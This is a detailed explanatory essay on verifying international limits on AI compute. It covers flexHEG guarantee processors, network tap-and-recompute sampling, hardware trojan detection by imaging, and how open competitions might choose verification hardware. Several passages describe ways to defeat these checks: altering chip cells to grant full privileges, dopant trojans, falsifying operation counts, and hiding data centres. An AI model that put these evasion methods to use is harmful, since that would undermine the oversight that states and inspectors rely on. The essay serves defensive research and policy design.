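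The enclosure is the weakest part. If someone drills through its walls, the electrical properties of a fine conductive mesh inside them change, and the device wipes its signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by discharging capacitors into it. But in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are harder to enclose securely because each gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls.

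In April 2025, four products held the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Their makers publish little about how the physical defences work, probably because doing so would help attackers. An open competition would need an enclosure that stays secure even when its design is public.

### How flexHEG would check a training run

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ operations. A large run uses many thousands of chips, and each one sees only its own part of the work. Petrie and Aarne's solution is for every guarantee processor to keep a log of all the chips whose work could have influenced its data:

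1. The operator turns every chip off for long enough to erase its memory, so that no results from earlier work remain.
2. Each guarantee processor picks a new identifier for its chip and sets the chip's count to zero. The count rises as the chip computes.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips it did not have in its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
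5. When the developer exports the finished model, the processor adds up the log and signs a certificate.

In a toy run, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back.

| | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives the data and finishes its work | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
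| A receives B's result | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, counting its work twice. The log for a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

A cheat could split one forbidden run into several legal ones by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as "data". The guarantee processors would therefore log a hash of everything that enters from outside. An auditor could later confirm that the hashed data was ordinary human-made material, or the rules could impose a waiting period before anyone uses new data. With a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ operations in legal steps of 10²⁶ would take more than two years.

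This bookkeeping is easier than measuring how many operations the chip has performed. The scheme assumes that the guarantee processor knows this number for its own chip, and Petrie and Aarne only list possible ways to find it, such as reading the chip's internal counters or estimating from its power use. A host able to falsify those readings could make the certificate false. To catch this, the processor could redo a random fraction of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would make it far more complicated than the 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector.

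The count can also miss work whose results never leave the chip. If a chip generates a thousand practice solutions to train a model and passes on only the best one, the operations spent on the other 999 may not appear in another chip's log.

### Tap-and-recompute

The other design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. Under the proposed system, a state does not trust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection.

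The design assumes that the host will cheat only if it can avoid getting caught. This makes the verifier's job much easier, because the verifier only has to make detection likely rather than prevent every violation. It can record everything the AI servers send and receive, then check a small random sample.

The recording device is a *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a cable. The verifier's taps sit inside the host's data centre, but only hashes of the traffic leave the building. A hash reveals practically nothing about the data, yet the host cannot later substitute different data without changing the hash. Here is how the verifier might check one answer from a chatbot:

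1. A customer's question and the model's answer pass through an optical fibre. The tap hashes the traffic in batches without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends the hashes out over another fibre, which a splitter divides between host and verifier. The host computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides store the hashes.
3. The host keeps the traffic itself and records what it was. For example, it might declare that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 are an answer from Model M, which the agreement permits.
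4. Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick those hashes. It sends the request over a one-way link into an isolated room in the data centre, which contains at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. The host supplies the stored traffic, Model M and the settings it used. Each set of computers confirms that the traffic matches the hashes.
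6. Each set then gives Model M the same question and compares the result with the recorded answer. Further software checks whether the answer broke any rules, for instance by helping someone commit fraud.
7. If all the computers agree, a short message leaves the room to say that the sample passed.

If the host had run a forbidden Model N instead, Model M's answer in step 6 would normally differ from the recorded one. The host could not replace the recorded answer because the hash would no longer match.

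The answers have to match exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The host therefore has to record details that affect the order, such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation for a small model, using software not yet optimized for speed.

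No side needs to build a trustworthy AI chip for the room. Each side can use its own simple computer to give the question to a fast, untrusted machine while withholding the recorded answer. The fast machine cannot fake a match without access to that answer.

### What sampling can catch

If a fraction *p* of the host's records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. When 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, which makes the method practical.

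Sampling is much less effective against rare violations. If one record in a million is false, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one. Repeating those 3,000 checks every day for a year would raise the chance to about two in three. This would probably be enough for a rule against large-scale covert work, but not for a rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon, where a single answer might matter.

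A failed check does not prove that the host cheated. Missing traffic counts as a failure by the host, but a wrong answer might come from a faulty chip or a badly recorded setting. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let the host cheat safely. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks, but does not specify a procedure.

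A *zero-knowledge proof* might eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. It would let the host prove mathematically that Model M produced an answer without showing the verifier's computers the model or the conversation. These proofs are still slow. Proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 *tokens*, or pieces of words, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip. At that speed, three chips would need most of a day for 300 checks. Reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside such a proof is also unsolved.

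### A shared device or a shared protocol

Much of the case for a competition assumes that both states must accept the same physical device, as they would with FlexHEG. Tap-and-recompute is meant to avoid this requirement. Each state can build its own taps and computers from a common description, just as it can implement a published cipher for itself.

| | flexHEG | Tap-and-recompute |
|---|---|---|
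| What both states must accept | The processor, its software and the enclosure | A protocol, simple optical parts and the security of the building |
| What the verifier receives | A signed certificate | Hashes, and later a result for each sample |
| What must stay secret from the host | The signing key inside each device | Which samples the verifier will choose |
| Can it stop the AI chips? | Yes, if the states want that | No |

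A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security claims to hold. In flexHEG, both states depend on the same trusted computing base, which includes the guarantee processor, its software and the mechanisms that protect the key. A backdoor in any of these could defeat the whole system.

In Cankaya's design, the only parts that both sides have to trust are non-digital. A fibre splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Each side still needs its own trusted computing base, which can be small if it only computes hashes, compares results and controls what leaves the room. In TrustGuard, an earlier system, a small device checked a processor's output before releasing it. A prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct.

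Avoiding a shared chip forces both sides to rely heavily on guards, walls and inspections. The verifier would have to monitor continuously who enters the data centre and which equipment they touch. It would also need to stop the servers from sending data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks this is feasible if the aim is to keep hidden channels below about a thousand bits per second, which is too slow to be much use for covert AI work.

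The host needs far stricter protection in the isolated room, where the verifier's computers handle the host's models and customer data, because even a few leaked bits could matter there. A malicious computer could leak one bit by pretending to disagree with the others, so the two sides would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate. A government that refuses to let foreign hardware near its best models would probably object to this room at least as strongly as to a flexHEG device.

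The designs also suit different rules. Cankaya's taps sit on the links that carry questions and answers, where traffic is relatively light. During training, chips exchange far more data over faster internal links. Monitoring that data would require either tapping those links or sealing off an area as large as the whole cluster. The flexHEG reports cover training, which many proposed agreements would limit, in more detail.

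As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs ever differed. It could also have two enclosures, one inside the other, with each bloc making one. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the price of an AI chip. But somebody still has to build the part that compares the outputs, and Aarne and Petrie leave the technical details for later.

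A competition for flexHEG would choose a device, and states would then have to check whether the manufactured chips matched the winning design. A competition for tap-and-recompute could instead choose a protocol and let each state make its own hardware, much as TLS can use either AES or SM4. The protocol looks like the better subject for a first competition, because each state would have to trust less of what its rival makes.

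### Hidden data centres

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the system needs, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both sides trust, because a government could work with its own companies to build a secret data centre. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it outside the design, arguing that the solutions are more political than technical.

FlexHEG has the same problem, which Aarne and Petrie discuss in much more detail. They propose registering AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' equipment, with random inspections of each. Officials would count the chips that already exist, starting from the manufacturers' records. Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained buildings and for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes.

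They concede that proving no secret government data centre exists would be very hard, partly because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. They expect that unregistered computing power could still shrink to a level comparable to other minor sources, such as gaming chips. That seems plausible for chips already sold to a few big cloud companies, but optimistic for chips that a government buys from its own country's factories in future.

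FlexHEG has one advantage over network taps, which stay behind when someone removes the chips. If its devices need regular licences, a chip moved to a secret site will stop working unless whoever moved it can defeat the enclosure. However, a country that can make its own AI chips can also make some without guarantee processors.

### Prototypes and missing pieces

The flexHEG reports describe one prototype, which measures power use. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that outside engineers could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. If it proved easy to add to existing hardware, perhaps by replacing the network card that connects chips to each other, deployment might take two to four years. Building it into new AI chips would take longer. They estimated that it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before such chips displaced those without it in advanced AI development, allowing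 for design work and the time older chips stay useful. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current expansion in data-centre construction.

Tap-and-recompute could use more existing equipment. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic in Frankfurt. But Cankaya's paper is a working draft that invites corrections, and it assumes that the system is already securely installed. It does not settle how to power the taps safely or where the verifier's end of the connection should be. Nobody has yet built one important component, a filter that uses fixed circuits to strip hidden signals from network traffic.

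Amodo is building a pilot of the recomputation approach on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers while tolerating small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty. A verifier can fill the memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments, which leaves the host no room to store anything else.

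Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. This is the field's closest equivalent to the public attacks on ciphers, although it uses one appointed team rather than inviting anyone to take part. Tests on a single rack also cannot show whether a method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner is determined to cheat.

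David (in Somerville), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes in a December 2026 survey of the field, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that verification tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Working verification hardware would let data centres reopen for permitted uses, which gives states a commercial reason to develop it before they agree on any limits.

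## Checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design

If a competition chose a flexHEG device, both states could study the winning design for years and still not know whether the device delivered to the data centre matched it. A state that doubts someone else's cipher program can write and test its own, but a chip can pass every such test and still contain circuits that are not in the published design.

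A careful user can hash a piece of software just before running it and compare the result with a published value. There is no equally convenient check for a chip, or, as slides from a 2024 talk at 38C3, a hacker congress in Germany, put it, "You Can't 'Hash' Hardware". The most thorough established method is to grind the chip down and photograph it with an electron microscope, which destroys it.

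### From source code to installed device

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in source code that looks much like software. Design programs translate the code into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a *layout*, a stack of drawings showing the position of every transistor and wire. The factory turns these drawings into masks, which act as stencils for printing the circuits onto silicon. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) follows a design through these stages and examines who has access at each one.

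| Step | What exists afterwards | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the design | Source code | The designers, and firms that sell them ready-made blocks |
| Translation | Netlist and layout | An outside design house, or the makers of the design software |
| Manufacture | Silicon wafers | Factory staff, or anyone who intercepts the layout file |
| Packaging and testing | Finished chips | Assembly and testing firms |
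| Delivery and installation | A working device | Distributors, couriers, the equipment maker and the host |

Outsiders can examine an open design, and software can compare its source code, netlist and layout. The steps after design are harder to check. *ZTEE*, a study of chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organization Flashbots, estimates that as many as ten parties may handle a chip between the factory and the buyer.

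The signing key needs separate protection. If a company generates the key and writes it into the chip, the company can keep a copy, and inspecting the chip under a microscope will not reveal this. Flashbots recommends that the chip generate its own key from electrical noise, preferably after most of those who handle the chip have finished with it.

### Hardware trojans

A *hardware trojan* is a malicious change to a chip made during design or manufacture. Most have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. In the hypothetical power meter, the trigger was three short bursts of activity and the payload was the false report that the chips were idle.

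A trojan's trigger could be one particular 64-bit number appearing on the chip's internal wires. Flashbots estimates that recognizing it takes more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors, a tiny fraction of the billions in a modern processor. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Ordinary factory tests are even less likely to find the trojan, because they look for manufacturing defects and a trojan leaves the intended circuits working.

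Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan outside research. This is only modestly reassuring, since few people take chips apart to look for trojans.

A trojan does not need extra transistors. Becker (2013) presented one made by changing the *dopants* in a few existing transistors. Dopants are small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon so that each part of a transistor conducts as it should. Changing them alters how the transistors behave but leaves every wire where the design puts it. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that Becker and three colleagues tried the idea on the design of the random-number generator in an Intel processor. A sabotaged generator can make keys guessable, as Dual EC could.

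A year after dopant changes were described as undetectable, other researchers used electron microscopy to make them visible. Doing this evenly across a whole chip would still be expensive, so most detection research focuses on cruder changes.

### The 2023 imaging study

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well an inspector could find such changes in complete chips (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*). Thorben Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, each with a finer process than the last. Engineers name processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller features. Moos could not alter the finished chips, so he altered the design files, which created the same mismatch as if a factory had departed from the design.

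The changes affected *standard cells*, the ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. One type, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. At four random places on each chip, the altered drawings showed empty filler where the silicon had a working cell. At six others, they showed the wrong kind of cell. In total, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, and the colleagues who had to find them did not know where to look.

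The researchers milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip to expose the cells, then took several thousand pictures with an electron microscope. Software matched the pictures to the layout, checked for connections where there should have been filler, and compared each working cell with another that had the same label.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
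|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised about one false alarm for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by hand. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that on the 28 nm chip a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

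All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, and the team hoped that sharper images and better software would catch such changes. A better microscope would cost millions of dollars, one team member told the trade-fair site COMPAMED. The study also did not show how well its method would work against a real attacker, because Moos had chosen the locations of the changes at random and an attacker would choose the changes that are hardest to see.

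### Cells that look alike

Three members of the team and new colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). They focused on *vias*, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined the dots from 50 examples into a clean pattern, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted the pattern for its label better than any other. This method found every replaced cell, including the three that the first study had missed, and cut the false alarms for replaced cells at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But on the 65 nm chip it produced over 5,000 false alarms, because bright blemishes in those pictures looked like vias.

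They then compared the cell types with one another. The 28 nm chip had five pairs of types that do different things but have the same pattern of dots. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had pairs with nearly the same pattern. The two cells in a pair typically do opposite things. For example, an *inverter* turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a *buffer* with the same pattern passes the signal on unchanged. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not tell such cells apart, so the first team's hope was only partly right.

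Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what an attacker could do with this. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the core treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered design. A simple test would expose the change, because any ordinary program could read protected memory. An attacker could hide the change behind a secret trigger, but that would require replacing many more cells, which would give an inspector more to find. Using tests and pictures together therefore works better than using either alone.

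Dorschel and colleagues also offer a fix, which is to tell the design software to avoid the nine types of cell that made up the five identical pairs. This made the 28 nm design only 0.013% larger and its timing 0.047% worse. An attacker could still swap in one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

Both studies assumed that the designers were honest and that the attacker used only cells from the factory's standard library. Dorschel and colleagues say that no practical defence exists against an attacker without such limits. This matters for an agreement between rivals, because a state that makes the verification chips in its own factories would have few such limits.

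### Finer processes

Modern AI chips use much finer processes than 28 nm, but microscopes can resolve small enough features, at least in places. Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2025), a trade magazine, published multi-beam electron microscope images that show individual connections in a 10 nm device. Imaging a whole chip would also be slow. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph about one square millimetre of their 28 nm chip. Nvidia's H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that rate would take about three and a half years. This is a good reason to put the verification functions on a small separate chip, as flexHEG does.

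X-rays can image the inside of a chip without the chip being ground down. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes three-dimensional images, published in 2024, with a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the sample was less than 5 micrometres across and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. An earlier version of the method imaged part of a 16 nm chip without cutting anything out, at a resolution of about 19 nanometres. Both methods needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the record image took 40 hours of data collection and that an upgrade to the accelerator could in theory reduce this to one hour.

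Laboratory X-ray machines are smaller but slower, and their images are less sharp. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, down from 240 hours with the previous detector. At that speed, imaging a piece of chip one millimetre square and 10 micrometres deep would take more than nine years.

Infrared imaging is a quicker but much rougher check. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes photographing a chip through its back while it is still attached to its circuit board. The pictures cannot show individual transistors or most of the wiring, but they might reveal an unexpected block of circuits, perhaps even one as small as the 64-bit trigger. Flashbots points out that the back of the chip must be exposed, which rules out the fine conductive mesh that flexHEG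 would use against tampering. Inspectors could take their pictures before the mesh is fitted, but later inspectors would then have to trust those earlier inspections.

### What sampling can show

The best checks destroy the chip, so the verifier has to take some devices apart and use them to judge the ones that stay in use. The arithmetic is the same as for checking a host's records. If 1% of the devices are altered, inspectors who examine 299 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. Imaging alone takes 36 hours per device, so one microscope would need more than a year to image all 299.

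This assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered device. If they have only a 50% chance of recognizing one, as with each replaced cell on the 28 nm chip in the first study, they need to inspect 598 devices for the same confidence. They cannot distinguish two cells that look identical, however many pictures they take.

Suppose the host orders 10,000 devices and inspectors destroy 299 of them.

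| Altered devices among the 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

If one device in 10,000 has been altered, inspectors would have to destroy 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. One altered device may be enough to cheat. In flexHEG's scheme for limiting training, the processor that exports the finished model adds up the log and signs the certificate. If that processor falsifies the certificate, the fraud succeeds even if the other 9,999 work as designed.

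A factory would need a second set of masks to alter only some of the chips in a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) suggests that an attacker might accept this expense for a valuable enough target. Swapping one chip during delivery could be cheaper.

Gerck (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, guessed that testing 5% of chips would be adequate. Perry Metzger had objected that sampling theory assumes randomly distributed events, and an attacker's changes are not random. This objection is weaker than it seems, because inspectors who pick chips at random have the same chance of finding an altered one wherever the altered chips are hidden. But there may be so few altered chips that the sample misses them all.

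Flashbots suggests a lottery to decide which buyer receives which chip, so that a dishonest manufacturer cannot send an altered one to a particular target. This would help less if the data centre's owner is the one cheating. The owner could send a secret signal to all its devices, see which one responds, and use that one for signing. The verifier could make this harder by choosing, at the last moment, several devices that must all sign.

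An inspector who finds a trojan may have trouble proving it. When Chinese cryptographers broke Malaysia's KAZ schemes, anyone could run the attack and recover the key. But an inspector who has ground away a chip has only pictures, which the accused state can call fakes. If every chip in the batch has the trojan, a second laboratory can take another one apart, but if only one chip had it, the physical evidence is gone. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop that did not reach a full solution, suggests doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount, and secretly adding deliberately altered chips to the samples to catch inspectors who do not really look. Two rival states could each have experts in the room from the first cut.

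### Open chips and older factories

Inspectors need a chip's final layout to compare it with pictures of the manufactured chip. OpenTitan, an open-source project that Google launched in 2019, designs security chips that store keys and check that a machine starts with approved software. Outsiders can read its source code and look for flaws. But the project does not publish the final layout, because layouts reveal details of a factory's process and factories impose strict secrecy on their customers. Buyers therefore cannot check the chip against a complete public layout.

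According to Flashbots, 130 nm is the most advanced process whose owner lets designers publish everything. Making the same chip at 130 nm can cost 20 times as much as at 28 nm, and the chip may run five to ten times slower or use five to ten times as much power. But a verification chip might not need a public layout. The factory could show the layout in confidence to inspectors from both states, similar to Flashbots' proposal for a committee of trusted reviewers. That would satisfy the two governments, but everyone else would have to rely on them.

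Older processes have larger features, which are easier to photograph. In the first study, inspectors found every change at 40 nm and above. Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector goes as far back as a 1970s processor. However, larger features also make it easier to probe a chip and extract its key, so an older process would help the verifier inspect the device before installation but also help the host attack it afterwards.

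Each side could also avoid the problem by making its own parts, as in tap-and-recompute. If the two must share a device, they could build it from *field-programmable gate arrays*, general-purpose chips whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. Johansson's *nasty attack vector to consider* (2014) quotes a message in which Warren Kumari argues that the manufacturer cannot easily predict which block will do what, and so does not know where to put a trojan. This protects against a trojan that targets one particular circuit, but not against one in the part of the chip that loads the configuration, which every buyer has to use.

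### Public contests in attack and defence

Outsiders already compete to insert and block hardware trojans. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues) reports a contest on 7 nm layouts. Four teams, totaling 23 designers, tried to arrange the circuits so that an attacker would have no room to add anything. They could not just fill the gaps with filler or spare cells, because an attacker can remove those without affecting how the chip works. Their layouts also had to meet every timing and manufacturing rule. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours. Three attackers spent about 1,080 hours and found exploitable weaknesses even in highly optimized layouts.

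The defending teams came from Fudan and Xidian universities in mainland China, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University. The organizers included researchers at New York University and Tallinn University of Technology. American and Chinese institutions have therefore already taken part in an open contest on hardware security. The organizers published the layouts, attacks and defences afterwards.

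Newer contests require entrants to use AI. In CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025), student teams used generative AI to add trojans, at three levels of difficulty, to a circuit that computes AES. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur won, and one from the University of New South Wales came second. CSAW gives no success rates, so the result is weak evidence of how good the models were at this.

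The next contest, IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge*, held in April and May 2026, added detection. Each team had a week to use language models to insert trojans into a large open-source design, then another week to use them to find the other teams' trojans and suggest repairs. Teams had to submit their code and complete logs of what the models did. The contest page gives the rules but no detection rates, which would be the most useful result for anyone planning to review a verification device this way.

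All three contests dealt with design files, so entrants never had to find out what a factory had made, which is the hardest part of the problem for rival states. Puschner and colleagues came closer to a public test of real silicon by releasing their pictures, design files and software. Anyone with a laptop can now try to find the changes, and Dorschel and colleagues used a laptop to find the three that the original team had missed.

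## How a competition for verification hardware would have to work

Outsiders can check what a factory made by examining pictures of a dismantled chip, but a competition also needs someone to write the rules, pay for the laboratories and pick a winner. Governments and standards bodies have divided these jobs in very different ways.

| Case | Who called for it | Who could submit | Who attacked it | What was public | Time | Who accepted the result |
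|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | NIST | Anyone | Anyone | Designs, attacks, reasons for the choice | 1997–2001 | The US, even for top secret data; users worldwide |
| Post-quantum contest | NIST | Anyone | Anyone | Designs, attacks, reports | 2016–2024 for the first standards | The US and many browsers; China is choosing its own |
| NGCC | ICCS (China) | Anyone | Anyone | Designs; ICCS promises reports | Since 2025 | No winners yet |
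| ZUC | 3GPP | One Chinese team | Paid reviewers, then anyone | Design and review report | 2009–2011 | 3GPP, as one of three options |
| Dual EC | NIST | The NSA | Anyone | Design, but not the origin of its constants | Standard from 2006 to 2014 | ISO and NIST, until NIST withdrew it |
| Simon and Speck | The US, at ISO | The NSA | Anyone | Design; a disputed rationale in 2017 | 2014–2018 | ISO's cryptographers refused |
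| Kuznyechik | Russia, at ISO | A Russian state centre and a company | Anyone | Design, but not the origin of its S-box | Ended 2019 | Russia and some neighbours; ISO refused |
| AVNG | The US, Russia and the IAEA | Their own laboratories | No outsiders | Partial descriptions | 1996–2009 | No treaty used it |
| UK–Norway barrier | Britain and Norway | Their own institutes | A few outside researchers | Hardware diagrams and software | 2007–2015 | No treaty used it |

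Inviting attacks was not enough to win acceptance. ISO's cryptographers refused Simon and Speck even though outsiders had written more than 70 papers analyzing them. ZUC was accepted with no rival entries, but its designers had to justify its components, and they repaired the flaws that outsiders found. Nine cases with so many differences can't prove much, but an explained and repairable design seems to have mattered more than having many competing entries.

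Other states also gave up very little by accepting AES or ZUC, because each could keep its own ciphers. The two nuclear instruments required more of states and received less outside scrutiny. But openness might not have saved them, because the United States and Russia had lost interest in the Trilateral Initiative by 2002 for other reasons.

### Separate ciphers, shared evidence

Verification requires more agreement than encryption does. A state that distrusts AES can decide on its own to encrypt its files with something else, and two states that communicate can support both families of algorithms and pick one for each connection, as TLS does. But verification evidence has to settle a question between two parties. If the American and Chinese records of a cable in a Chinese data centre differ, each side can say the other's is wrong, and the check has failed even if one record is accurate.

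The two states could still build their own recorders, as in tap-and-recompute, but they would have to agree exactly on what counts as a record. Any shift in the input changes a hash completely, so if one tap starts its batches one byte later than the other, none of their hashes will match, even though the same traffic passed through both.

The United States and China would not have to agree on a hash function, because each record could contain both an American SHA-256 hash and a Chinese SM3 hash of the same batch, like the paired signatures suggested earlier.

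At least one Chinese commentator wants evidence of this general kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on a Tsinghua University website, Dong favours tamper-evident records, not held solely by the developer, of which model ran and what it did. One writer's view is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

### Berson's questions

Berson wrote his 2020 account of AES for a workshop on nuclear command and communications, where the practical question was whether states could develop a new crisis hotline in a similar way. He attributed AES's success to a clear vision, explicit requirements, trust among the participants and an existing community. For the hotline, he mostly raised questions about these factors without answering them. The same questions are worth asking about AI verification, and some of the answers are discouraging.

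NIST had a clear goal that fitted in one sentence. It wanted a public, unclassified algorithm that could protect sensitive government information well into the 21st century. Nobody can state the goal of AI verification as a whole that clearly, because states have not agreed on what to limit. But a competition could set an equally clear goal for a component, such as a tap that records everything crossing a given fibre. A tap would be useful under several different agreements, so its designers could start work before states agree on one.

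On requirements, Berson asked whether the parties could specify the hotline's interfaces precisely, and whether they could state and rank the criteria for judging it. A tap's interface is easy to specify, but its resistance to tampering is harder because no one can test whether a device is "secure against a state." Organizers would have to replace that standard with a budget, a time limit and a list of permitted tools for attackers.

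Trust is harder still. Berson pointed out that governments may regard a hotline as a legitimate target for spying, and asked whether they could resist subverting the project while it was under way. A device beside a rival's best AI models would be an even more tempting target. After Dual EC, it would be unwise to assume that governments will resist, so the contest has to be able to withstand attempted sabotage by a sponsor.

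AES drew on a community that had existed since 1982, when cryptographers founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research. Almost every AES designer belonged to the association, and about 200 people came to each of the three AES conferences. For the hotline, Berson cautiously said yes to involving cryptographers but expected that adding military and policy people from hostile countries would be difficult. A competition for verification hardware would also need chip engineers, data-centre operators and laboratories that take chips apart. Some of them have already met in contests on hardware trojans, but they have no equivalent of the cryptographers' forty years of conferences.

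Export controls would be a bigger problem than they were for AES, when foreigners could rewrite the candidates' code from the published descriptions. Foreign testers could not rebuild a sample device in the same way, because its manufacture is what they would be testing. The two governments would need to exempt test units from export controls before the competition began.

Berson also advised allowing years for the work and holding conferences on the participants' territories. He did not think a hotline needed new cryptography. A tap doesn't either, since SHA-256 and SM3 already exist, so the competition could skip developing new algorithms, one of the slowest parts of earlier contests.

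### Open development and bug bounties

Any joint project between rivals could benefit one at the other's expense. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of work by whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. It rates verification and shared protocols as easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

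Verification carries a greater risk of exposing secrets and enabling sabotage. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a rival's chips to build checks into them, and an inspector who counts the chips may also learn how the building is guarded. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices don't depend on the design of the AI chip, which avoids part of this problem. A tap on a cable has this advantage over a check built into the chip.

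They also warn of "verification backdoors", which a rival could insert during joint development and later use to feign compliance. They suggest developing everything in the open, for example as open-source software with large *bug bounties* (payments to anyone who reports a flaw).

Bounties would attract reviewers to parts of a device that nobody would study for fame. A bounty would not have fixed Dual EC, because Shumow and Ferguson found its flaw without one in 2007 and NIST still kept the generator for another seven years. The rules must therefore also say what the organizers have to do when someone reports a flaw.

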